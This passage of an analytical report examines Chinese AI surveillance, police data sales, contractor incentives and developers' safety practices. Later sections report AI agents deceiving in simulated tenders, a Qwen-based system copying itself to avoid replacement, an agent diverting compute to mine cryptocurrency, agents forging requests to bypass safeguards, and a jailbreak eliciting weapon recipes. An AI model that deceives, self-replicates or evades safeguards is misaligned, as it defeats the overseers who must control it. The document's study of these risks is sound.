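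*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) recounts a related argument from Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024). Pei argues that the Chinese Communist Party created several security and intelligence bodies partly to avoid depending on a single agency and its version of events. The leadership can also play the agencies off against each other to keep them all subordinate. Pei thinks this is one reason Chinese surveillance needs so many people. He considers the Party's millions of informers and spies more important to its survival than cameras or AI.

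Splitting up surveillance tends to leave systems that don't work together. Weber reports that Chinese cities and provinces bought technology from different firms, and that police software often doesn't work with other services even in the same city. Rivalry between agencies explains only part of this, since local governments also bought their systems separately. The central government evidently sees this as a problem, because it has spent about fifteen years trying to combine the data, with the aim of watching everything on one screen.

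Incompatible systems have some advantages for control. An intruder who gets into one agency's network does not automatically get into the others, and a fault in one model doesn't affect every police force. But agencies often need the same information, and if each keeps its own copy, more people can steal it. Suppose one user in 10,000 sells data each year. If 5,000 people have access to a database, the chance of at least one sale in a year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39%. If four agencies each give 5,000 people access to a copy, the chance is 86%.

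Divided systems also make it easier to avoid blame. If three agencies contribute to a watch list and it leads to the arrest of the wrong people, each can say that the bad data came from another. An AI agent working across several systems would also be harder for people to control, since the police could shut down their copy while its passwords still worked in the other systems. Dividing his services protects a ruler against any one of them, but may leave him with nobody to hold responsible when a shared system fails.

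### Insiders who sold records

The best evidence that officers sell surveillance data comes from court cases. A Beijing police officer named Nie looked up people's criminal records in the internal police system and emailed the results to an employee of a firm that vets job applicants. An auxiliary officer helped him. *Beijing Cop Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (Tang, 2019) reports that Nie sold more than 50,000 records and took over 320,000 yuan in bribes, or about 6 yuan (roughly one US dollar) a record. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and fined him 300,000 yuan.

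Nie already had permission to use the system, so he didn't have to break into anything. A limit on searches or a supervisor who read the logs and asked why one officer needed so many criminal records might have stopped him.

Other state employees hold data useful for surveillance. In May 2026 China's Supreme People's Court publicised the case of a railway station employee in Foshan who sold the travel details of passengers, including pop stars. He made about 190,000 yuan and was sentenced to three years and eight months in prison, China Daily reported.

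Nobody has published a figure for how common such sales are among the police. Prosecutors charged more than 5,400 people with personal-data offences in the first eleven months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026), but that total covers offenders of every kind. MLex's *China's Sichuan police target data theft, AI abuse in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reported that police in Sichuan disclosed ten alleged cases in August 2026, some involving insider leaks, but it did not identify police officers among the insiders. Since the police investigate most of these crimes, the published cases may understate police involvement.

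Officers in democracies sell data too. A former Washington patrol officer received 20 months in prison for taking bribes in return for non-public police information about traffic crash victims (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former MPD Officer Sentenced to 20 Months in Prison*). An autocracy that collects more data and tolerates less outside scrutiny may give its officers more opportunities to sell it, but these cases can't establish that.

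### Police data left open

In late June 2022, an anonymous seller on a hacker forum offered what appeared to be a Shanghai police database for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. The seller claimed to have 23 terabytes of data on a billion Chinese citizens and posted a sample of 750,000 entries, with names, national ID numbers, addresses and police reports. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that AFP and cybersecurity experts had confirmed that some of the sample was authentic but couldn't determine the size of the full database.

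Carelessness seems to have caused the breach. The database did not meet basic rules on security and data quality, according to *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* by MERICS, a German research institute, and it was apparently accessible without a password. MERICS also cited earlier leaks from official databases that exposed the facial data of thousands of Beijing residents and personal information on two million Party members in Shanghai. It concluded that the authorities put state security ahead of data protection.

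The German broadcaster DW reported a more recent exposure. A cybersecurity researcher who uses the name NetAskari opened an unsecured Chinese dashboard and found files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including his own. The files contained passport photographs, private phone numbers and visa details. The dashboard held real police data but was a demonstration version of a tracking system for the police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics, so a contractor rather than the police may have left it open.

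These exposures are evidence of poor access control, but not of corruption. Nobody has shown that a police officer profited from either one, and both fit the simpler explanation that people neglect security work when they get little reward for it.

### What sellers claim

Criminals in China openly advertise for insiders. SpyCloud, an American company that sells protection against stolen data, found their notices on the messaging app Telegram. One said the most profitable work involved people with access to bank statements or call records, including people in the Public Security Bureau, China's police. The recruiter offered commissions in virtual currency and promised to teach recruits how to avoid getting caught. Other sellers claimed to have agents inside telephone companies who could see which websites customers visited.

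SpyCloud observed the advertisements, but they don't prove that any police officer replied. Its researchers said in a sponsored interview in January 2025 that the Chinese data market often depends on lasting access through insiders (The CyberWire, *Research Saturday 1.11.25*, 2025). Nie's conviction makes the claim believable, but SpyCloud sells security and has an interest in dramatic titles, such as the one its researchers gave this work, "China's Surveillance State is Selling Citizen Data as a Side Hustle". Its evidence also doesn't show how much of the data came from state employees.

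Large collections of stolen records are equally hard to trace. In January 2026 researchers found 8.7 billion records about Chinese people on an exposed server. SpyCloud extracted 6.38 billion unique records, and about 2.5 billion of them contained a national ID number. China has fewer than 2.5 billion people, so many must appear more than once. Someone apparently assembled the collection from many earlier breaches, and nobody has shown that it came from a state body.

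### Buying a search in Moscow

Moscow uses facial recognition to search footage from its large camera network. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the Russian digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda, tested an online seller's claim that outsiders could buy access to the system. She paid about 16,000 roubles (roughly $200) and sent photographs of herself. According to Roskomsvoboda, the seller sent back a list of places where cameras had recorded a matching face over the previous month.

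Russian investigators later opened a criminal case against two police officers, though that doesn't establish their guilt. Kuznetsova's purchase is better evidence than an advertisement because she knew where she had been and could check the answer. Her test showed that a stranger could buy a search, but not how often others did.

Nie sold existing records, whereas the Moscow seller sold a new face-recognition search. That could be more dangerous for a ruler, because a buyer could follow a minister, a judge or a member of the ruler's own guard as well as an opposition activist. As with the health codes in Henan, the failure seems to have been in restricting who could use the system, not in human control of it.

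### Why a security service might want human control

Security officers have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control, even though their interests can threaten the ruler's in other ways. They would be nearby if it failed, and the ruler could blame them or give their work to a rival agency. They might also worry that a system able to act without them would replace them.

Weber considers rogue AI a new weakness of the Chinese regime, since some language models have already lied or disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them. He imagines a patrol robot that stops accepting an officer's instructions because it judges them inefficient. His evidence about the police is more reassuring, because Chinese officers follow a maxim of "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Their robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to make arrests. Officers also say that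 people are still needed for their emotional intelligence and ability to handle a complex crisis.

Such arguments protect jobs as well as human control. According to Weber, the Party wants surveillance that needs little human participation. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang to try it. People there still set its goals and approve crucial decisions. If the Party tried to remove that approval to save labour, police officers might defend it out of self-interest, and could then keep more human control than their superiors wanted.

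But keeping officers employed does not ensure that they can stop a system. An officer can approve every arrest without knowing how to shut down the software used to select the suspects. Fear of runaway systems is also not prominent in the security services' public statements. The Minister of State Security's September article focused far more on foreign threats than on this risk.

### When fear produces care and when it produces secrecy

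Suppose a security service discovers that its AI agent has taken actions nobody ordered. It can report the problem to the ruler or hide it. Let reporting cost the service r, in lost budget or careers, and let h be the cost if the ruler discovers a cover-up. If the chance of discovery is d, the service will report the problem when

r < d × h

The same comparison affects how hard the service works to prevent faults. It will choose the less harmful response to a fault, so the harm it suffers from the fault is the smaller of r and d × h. The greater that harm, the more effort it will put into prevention. The table shows what happens if the harm from a discovered cover-up is 10.

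| Chance that the ruler would find out anyway | Mild ruler (reporting costs 4) | Harsh ruler (reporting costs 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hides the fault, expected cost 2 | Hides the fault, expected cost 2 |
| 60% | Reports it, cost 4 | Hides it, expected cost 6 |
| 95% | Reports it, cost 4 | Reports it, cost 9 |

If the ruler would probably find out about faults anyway, harsh treatment makes the service more careful, and it still reports them. If he almost certainly wouldn't find out, harshness gains him nothing. When the chance of discovery is between these extremes, harshness makes the service more careful, but it stops reporting the faults that do occur. The ruler may then take the lack of reports as a sign that the system is working and give it more power.

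This is a particular problem for human control of AI, because a fault in a closed police network may never become known outside it, whereas stolen records may appear on a public forum. Rival agencies make discovery more likely only if they can see into one another's systems. If the systems are incompatible and secret, the ruler has the drawbacks of divided agencies but little of the supervision he hoped for.

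Keeping files on subordinates may not help a ruler either. Hubert and Little modelled the use of *kompromat*, damaging material that a superior can release to ruin a subordinate's reputation. The threat can make a subordinate's reports more honest, but it can also end all communication with someone who would have told the truth without it. A security chief who expects his report of a runaway system to end up in such a file might decide to fix the problem quietly or not mention it.

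The known cases are only limited evidence of how often services hide faults. Outsiders publicized the Shanghai database, and inspectors in Henan announced punishments over the red health codes only after a public outcry. Both cases look more like secrecy than candour. But a service that confessed privately to the ruler would leave no public record, so researchers are least likely to find the cases in which fear made officers honest.

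## Contractors that are paid to deliver systems

A security service can report or hide a fault in its AI system only after someone notices it, and that person often works for the firm that built the system. The firm makes money by winning a tender, delivering what it promised and passing the customer's acceptance test. It has a business reason to work on controllability only if the customer asks for it and can check it, or can penalize the firm for neglecting it.

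Chinese agencies must publish records of their bids, so outsiders know more about these contracts than about most police work. But the records sit on scattered web pages that often disappear without notice, according to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022). *State of Surveillance* (Batke and Ohlberg, 2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found that authorities in 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. A notice shows what officials wanted, but they may not have installed it or used it well.

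### From tender to payment

Many buyers specify a surveillance system as a list of equipment. In 2024, police in Jintan, a district of Changzhou, signed a contract for six servers to analyse data, three to search it, and extra storage for data from sources including WeChat and Douyin, China's version of TikTok. The servers came from Zhongke Kekong, a Chinese maker. Its name includes *kekong*, the word for "controllable", so an inspector could take the label as proof of supply control.

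Other buyers describe what the system should be able to do. ChinaFile found that police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, wanted an algorithm that could recognize people wearing wigs and fake moustaches, and that two counties in Gansu used identical language to request a daily risk score for everyone on camera. Tenders can also specify whom to watch. Officials in Henan ordered a system to track journalists and foreign students, among others, with 3,000 face-recognition cameras. Neusoft won the 5 million yuan contract and had two months from signing to finish the work, Reuters (2021) reported. Reuters later examined 50 tenders for software that compiles a file on each person, and nine indicated that it would be used to identify Uyghurs. In some of the others, the software was only a single line in a list of equipment.

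A contractor may sell a product that another firm made. In April 2026 the police in Neihuang county, Henan, signed a contract with a local electronics dealer for 221 Hikvision cameras at 580 yuan each. The dealer can replace a broken camera but probably can't correct a fault in Hikvision's software, so it adds another link to the chain of delegation.

Contractors often charge a single price for a system and the services that come with it. In 2023, Luoyang's police agreed to pay 730,000 yuan for face-recognition equipment, including software, installation, training and warranty service. When the price is fixed, any testing beyond what the buyer requires reduces the contractor's profit.

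The buyer then has to decide whether to accept the work. A Shanghai subdistrict's contract with the telecom company China Unicom gave the firm three months to install new equipment and have it accepted against an attached checklist. The subdistrict could hire an outside laboratory to help, but didn't have to. In another Shanghai district, a police contract worth 4.2 million yuan allowed quality to be judged by national, industry or company standards. If these conflicted, the buyer could choose which to apply, but it would need enough technical knowledge to choose well.

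Maintenance contracts pay firms to keep systems running. Lingchuan county in Guangxi agreed to pay China Mobile 5.5 million yuan under a 2026 contract that includes maintaining 2,254 cameras. The firm must inspect the system daily, test it fully every quarter, and ensure staff can view, search and replay the footage. These requirements are sensible for a camera network, and a county official can check them from a desk.

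The police also depend on the supplier after accepting the system. In Shanghai's Changning district, they ran their image network on a version of Huawei's cloud software that reached end of life on 31 December 2025. Huawei stopped providing patches and technical support, and the police could no longer expand the platform, according to the tender for an upgrade. Huawei is Chinese, so the police had supply control in the usual sense, but Huawei's timetable still determined when they had to buy again.

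The warranty determines who initially pays if something fails later, and in the Shanghai subdistrict's contract it lasts two years. For a command system that Shanghai's police ordered in 2025, any firms that bid together would share liability for the whole contract, so they couldn't blame one another as rival agencies can. But a warranty is easiest to enforce when equipment breaks. If face recognition gradually worsens as the cameras age or the watch list grows, the system may still meet its specification, and the contractor can argue that it delivered what the police ordered.

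### Clauses that protect data

These contracts have more terms on access control than on human control. The Luoyang contract includes confidentiality terms. The Changning police buy network security separately, through a one-year service contract. It covers 108 security devices, vulnerability scans and an engineer stationed at their information centre, who must have at least three years' experience. The engineer makes break-ins less likely but is also one more person who could sell data.

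*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines two stricter contracts. Yitu, a face-recognition firm, had to give the railway police in Nanjing all the source code and documents it developed for them and keep no copies. It also had to return the police's data and delete it from its systems. Huawei accepted similar terms when it supplied cloud services to Sichuan's provincial government. If it fails to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, it owes 30% of the contract's value.

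The Sichuan contract also penalizes cover-ups. If Huawei breaches its duties, it must pay 20% of the contract's value. If it fails to report a major security incident promptly, it must refund everything it has received and pay a further 20%, plus any compensation needed to cover the government's losses.

Suppose the contract is worth 100 and Huawei discovers a serious leak that was its own fault. Before any compensation, reporting the leak costs Huawei 20 and being caught covering it up costs 120. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 20/120, or about 17%. But suppose Huawei must also compensate the government for 100 worth of damage. Reporting then costs 120 and being caught costs 220, so reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above about 55%. The clause works best for small leaks, because the more damage a leak does, the more the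 firm can save by hiding it.

A comparable clause on human control might require the contractor to show that an officer can halt the system, undo its last actions and keep working without the system. None of the terms described above requires this. Such a requirement could be in a technical annex, where Chinese buyers put much of the engineering detail. But a contractor has little reason to suggest it, since it would add a way to fail the acceptance test.

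### What firms gain beyond the fee

A police contract can also help a firm develop products for other customers. A firm that trains an algorithm on street video for the police might later use what it learned to track shoppers in a store. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether access to government data has this effect.

The three economists studied Chinese face-recognition firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Using a method called triple differences, they measured how firms' software releases changed after the first contract, allowed for industry-wide trends, and compared the change between firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Because both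 groups worked for the police, this comparison helps separate the effect of data from the effects of the money, reputation and connections that any police contract brings.

| Extra software products from a data-rich contract, compared with a data-scarce one | After three years | Increase over the pre-contract level |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government products | 2.9 | 51.9% |

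The two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts, which makes it less likely that the police gave data-rich contracts to firms that were already speeding up. The results also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out firms working for governments in their home province. The main weakness is that they inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not observe any data being transferred. They also counted products without measuring their profits, and the program that sorted products by customer type was right only about 72% of the time.

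Cheng and Lim doubt that access to government data explains why these firms innovate. The Yitu and Huawei contracts forbid the firms from keeping government data, and a project manager at a state-owned enterprise in Beijing told them that such data is stored only in government databases. They suggest that firms innovate because government customers pay them to adapt their products, and that they train their algorithms on public, synthetic or privately collected data instead. But when Beraja and colleagues controlled for the value of each contract and the tasks it required, their estimates barely changed, which counts against the idea that money and customisation explain the whole effect.

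Both accounts could be partly right. A firm can delete the police's video but keep an algorithm trained on it, or engineers who learned how to handle that much video. Yitu's duty to hand over custom-made code would prevent some of this, but its engineers would still keep what they learned. Cheng and Lim also accept that informal sharing could happen outside the contracts, though they found no conclusive evidence of it.

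The dispute matters for access control because any benefit from the data gives a contractor a reason to resist strict limits on access to it. Beraja and colleagues found that firms submitted lower bids for data-rich contracts. Suppose a system costs 5 million yuan to build and the firm expects to earn another 1 million from what it learns. It can bid 4 million and still break even. A police chief who accepts that bid can report the savings to his superiors, while the ruler bears the risk that a private firm will keep data it shouldn't.

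Firms also benefit from government investment and regulation. Cheng and Lim studied 15 companies that Beijing has designated as AI champions and found that state shareholders owned an average of only 6.17% of each company. These shareholders still influence strategy. At iFlytek, for instance, a subsidiary of state-owned China Mobile has a seat on the board and on a committee that advises on investment and research.

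Local governments mostly use money to get firms to cooperate. Cheng and Lim report that Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, and another 100 million to help pay for their use. Cities also relax oversight to attract firms. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis before any national law settled who was liable for an accident, and Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024. That year one collided with a pedestrian. This support aligns firms with the central government's interest in growth, but may make them less careful about keeping their systems under human control.

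The firms also help to write AI standards. SenseTime represented computer-vision companies in a national body for AI standards, and iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei have served on similar committees. Officials need their expertise, but a supplier has little reason to make a standard demanding when its own product may later be judged by it.

### Why alerts don't reveal a bad system

Even a buyer who wants a reliable system may not be able to tell whether he has one. If only ten of the million people in the earlier screening example were real threats, a system that is right 99% of the time would flag nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

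A useless product can look good by the same numbers. The table compares four systems a vendor might sell. "Accuracy" is the share of all people the system classifies correctly.

| System | Real threats flagged, on average | Total alerts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people | 9.9 | 10,010 | 99.0% |
| Poor: catches half of threats and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people | 5 | 10,005 | 99.0% |
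| Useless: flags 1% of people at random | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| Silent: never flags anyone | 0 | 0 | 99.999% |

A buyer who counts alerts can't tell the first three systems apart, because they differ by at most ten alerts and chance alone would typically change the total by about 100 from one screening to the next. Investigating every alert would help a little, but it would not reveal the threats the system missed. The silent system has the highest accuracy because nearly everyone is innocent.

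A vendor can therefore mislead a buyer without lying about the numbers. It might demonstrate the good system on 1,000 photographs, 500 of which show people on a watch list. The system would correctly flag 495 of those people and wrongly flag five of the others, so 99% of its alerts would be right. But only about 0.1% of its alerts would be right on the street, where real threats are rare.

The police can run a better test for some products. They could add 200 officers to a face-recognition watch list, send them past the cameras and count how many the system finds. The good system should find about 198 and the poor one about 100. Such a test is much harder to run on software that is supposed to predict which strangers will become dangerous, because the police can't easily identify 200 future dissidents to test it on. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly find AI more dependable for confirming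 a known suspect's identity than for picking unknown threats out of a large population.

An unreliable system also weakens human control. Officers can't sensibly overrule it unless they know when it is likely to be wrong. If the vendor has convinced them that it is 99% accurate, they may defer to alerts that are nearly all mistaken.

### SenseTime and iFlytek

SenseTime, a face-recognition company listed in Hong Kong, shows how a contractor can become less dependent on the state. Its "Smart City" business, which sells mainly to public bodies, brought in nearly half of its revenue in 2021 and less than a third in 2022. By 2024, generative AI accounted for more than 60% of revenue. These shares are only a rough guide to its dependence on the state, since government bodies buy generative AI too.

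Slow payment gave SenseTime a good reason to move, and the company has had to write down large sums that customers owed it. iFlytek, which sells voice recognition and AI products to schools, courts, hospitals and households, ended 2023 with unpaid customer bills worth more than half of that year's revenue. A buyer that hasn't paid has some power over the contractor because it could withhold the money until a fault is fixed. But if a city pays late because it is short of cash, careful work won't bring the money any sooner, and the contractor has less to spend on that work.

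Investors can't easily see how much care these companies take. Accounting rules require them to report what they spend on research and development, but not what they spend on access controls or on testing whether people can stop a system. A company that cut this work would probably report a higher profit.

Investors can react quickly when a company fails to control its product's output. On 24 October 2023 iFlytek's shares fell by 10%, the exchange's daily limit, after reports that one of its learning tablets for children contained an essay critical of Mao Zedong. The company lost about 12 billion yuan in market value. iFlytek blamed material from an outside supplier, removed it and disciplined the staff responsible. Earlier that month the company had also reported a steep drop in profit, so the essay may not explain the whole fall.

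iFlytek suffered without the regulator having to fine it, because investors could read the essay and guess how the authorities might respond. By comparison, a 20% penalty on a contract the size of Lingchuan's would be about 1.1 million yuan. Investors might react just as strongly if a police system ignored a shutdown command, but they would first have to hear about it, and neither the police nor the contractor would be eager to tell them.

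### SenseNets and i-Soon

SenseNets, a Shenzhen company that sold face recognition and crowd analysis to the police, left a database open on the internet without a password. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found it in February 2019. It held names, ID numbers, addresses and photographs for more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang, and about 6.7 million location records from a single day. The database had apparently been open for months. SenseNets' tracking could still work well for the police during that time, so they had no obvious reason to complain.

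In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign and domestic targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In leaked chats, employees complained about low pay. Another hacking contractor, Chengdu 404, had sued i-Soon over a software development contract, which suggests that these suppliers also bought work from one another. An agency that hires one firm may therefore be trusting the staff of several firms.

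American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. They alleged that the firm dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus, and that it sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell the stolen data to Chinese agencies. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the customers were paying for results without fully controlling how the contractor obtained them.

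Both cases concern access control, and neither shows that AI escaped human control. i-Soon was also not mainly an AI company. But the cases weaken the assumption that a firm will be careful because its customers are the police.

### Does a powerful customer make a contractor careful?

A contractor has much to lose by disappointing a state that can cancel its contracts, exclude it from future tenders and prosecute its managers. It also hopes to sell to the same customer again, so it might do careful work even where the contract doesn't require it. These incentives are probably the best reason to expect contractors to share the ruler's interest in control.

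The strength of this reason depends on whether care changes what the customer sees. Suppose extra testing costs 200,000 yuan and losing the customer would cost 5 million. For a chatbot, the testing might cut the chance of a politically embarrassing answer that loses the customer from 30% to 10%. That saves an expected 1 million yuan, so the testing is worth paying for. For a software agent, the testing might cut the chance of a visible loss of control that loses the customer from 2% to 1%. That saves an expected 50,000 yuan, which is less than the testing costs. The contractor depends equally on the customer in both cases, but the risk of losing the customer gives it enough reason to pay for output control and not for human control.

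Local governments buy most surveillance systems, so a firm that disappoints one county may be able to sell to the next. The central government could keep a national record of contractors' failures and bar the worst contractors from tenders. A failure would then cost a firm well over 5 million yuan, but only if someone reported it.

A firm that depends on one police bureau has the most reason to please that bureau, whose interests may differ from the ruler's. If the bureau's chief wants a log that his staff can edit, the firm can build it and be paid, or refuse and risk losing the next order. The ruler, who doesn't sign the acceptance form, would want a log that nobody in the bureau could alter.

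## Model developers that answer to markets and regulators

A police bureau can tell a contractor what kind of control it wants, because it is the customer and approves the finished work. The companies that train general AI models have no such customer. Millions of people use their chatbots, programmers abroad download their models, and most users choose by price and performance. The state deals with developers mainly as a regulator, and increasingly as a shareholder, and has checked the political content of their models' output for years. If a ruler's interest reaches developers to the extent that compliance is easy to check, they can be expected to put more effort into preventing forbidden answers than into making sure people can stop their agents.

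Most of the evidence comes from four developers. Alibaba is a shopping and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing startup that went public in January 2026. Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund billionaire.

### Answers that follow Beijing's line

In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. It used ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media on subjects such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. The models repeated the claim or dodged the question 60% of the time in English and about 67% of the time in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. NewsGuard also tested ten Western models on two of the claims,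 and almost all of those models contradicted both.

These figures are consistent with strong output control, but they don't isolate its effect. A model may repeat Beijing's account of a disputed reef because its developer trained it to, or because most of the Chinese text about the reef in its training data contains the same account. NewsGuard also counted evasions together with false answers, so its totals don't show how often the models refused to answer.

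After the e-reader maker Boox switched its AI assistant to a Chinese model, the assistant blocked the words "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for Xi, and denied the Uyghur genocide. Customers complained, and Boox went back to an assistant powered by OpenAI. In the two-task model's terms, censorship made it harder for the Chinese model's developer to win business abroad, a disadvantage the developer had accepted.

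Chinese testers look for forbidden content even in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which many users ignore. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, and the financial technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk.

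### Recipes for anthrax

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* recounts how researchers at the China Media Project jailbroke R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, wording their requests so that the models ignored their safeguards. In about five minutes, both models gave them instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and napalm, among other things. People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had since blocked it.

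The regime presumably doesn't want chatbots to explain anthrax, so these answers were a failure of output control as well as a danger to the public. They don't show that a model would ignore an order to stop. A developer could pass the official test and still fail the researchers' test, because the researchers worked in English, while a Chinese regulator is more likely to test in Chinese and to ask directly.

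Chinese developers also differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks, although they answer to the same regulator. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, tested this in 2025. MiniMax M2 resisted every attempt, as did Anthropic's Claude, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. DeepSeek's model resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42%, and two of Alibaba's models 84% and 32%. If the rules determined how much work developers did on jailbreaks, the scores should be closer together.

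### Safety results for 31 models in 857

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, checked whether nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 models (3.6%) had published results specific to that model, and only nine had them by launch, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all.

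A result counted if it gave a number or a substantial conclusion on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had tested the model did not count. SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, the news site Arab48 explained. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and released nine smaller versions would therefore score one in ten. The total also included 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

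Developers may have run many tests without publishing them. We know they do this for output control, because the CAC requires such tests before a public chatbot can launch. They may also run private tests for dangerous capabilities, but no binding rule requires these, so we have less reason to assume they exist. The report also gave no comparable count for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major models, but these could also cover a low share of their releases.

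The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how the firm counted small versions. SemiAnalysis noted that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks as a model becomes more capable.

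### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table shows some of the grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and Mistral, a French developer, the lowest.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
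|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, which includes harmful answers, user privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content. They scored higher in that category than Meta, which got a D-. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, and on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Existential safety is the closest the index comes to measuring human control.

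Chinese firms' grades partly reflect Chinese law. In the previous edition, from December 2025, reviewers said binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave these firms a stronger baseline on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. By the summer, the reviewers thought the firms' ratings reflected regulation more than the firms' own leadership. They described leaving long-term safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". This suggests that the centre's wishes reach developers when it writes them into binding rules.

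But Mistral, which doesn't operate under an autocrat, got the same failing grades on risk assessment and existential safety, and no company scored above a D+ on existential safety. A weak commitment to human control is clearly not unique to China. The index also depends on what companies disclose, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer its survey.

### Tests without names

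CAICT has tested models for more than forbidden content. It released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. In July 2025 it assessed the safety and security of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Most of its published results don't name the model.

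Anonymous results can still help a ministry if CAICT passes on the names privately. They do little to change a developer's incentives, because customers don't know which models to avoid and investors don't know which shares to sell. CAICT invites companies to register for its tests and works with an industry alliance to recruit them, so naming the worst performers might discourage some from taking part. It planned to publicise the results of its 2026 round and award certificates. Certificates reward developers that pass, but those that expect to fail can choose not to take part.

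ChinAI also reported that researchers at Peking University found a short phrase, about the distance between two paths in a tree, that sent R1 into endless reasoning. This wasted computing power, but the model stayed under human control because an operator could still shut down the computer.

### Agents that lied in tests

In late September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents on agents powered by Chinese models, which appears in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown.

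In one experiment, AI agents competed for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents using models from Alibaba and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, compared with 84% for those using DeepSeek's. The agents became more deceptive when they could learn from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly, so Chinese developers weren't unusually careless in this respect.

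An experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai came closer to a loss of human control. A system running on one of Alibaba's Qwen models learned that it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. Most of the cases Reuters reviewed occurred in controlled experiments, many of them designed to expose failures, so they show what a model can do under pressure more than what it usually does. Kimi K3's escape from the British institute's sandbox also happened during a test.

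Two other cases arose during ordinary development. Researchers building ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and it then tightened its access controls. Each company's interest in a working product gave it a reason to act, since ignoring the problem would have meant losing computing power or useful training data. No rule explains DeepSeek's public disclosure, which counts against the idea that developers care only about what a regulator can check.

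### Who persuaded the developers to limit hacking?

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities. They linked this to the draft export controls of 16 October, which would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. If the draft caused the change, it affected what developers built before it took effect, but the dates make this unlikely for some of the models.

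| Developer | What it did | When | Could the draft have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and delayed its open weights | August | No |
| Moonshot | Removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Before 23 October | Unlikely without advance notice |
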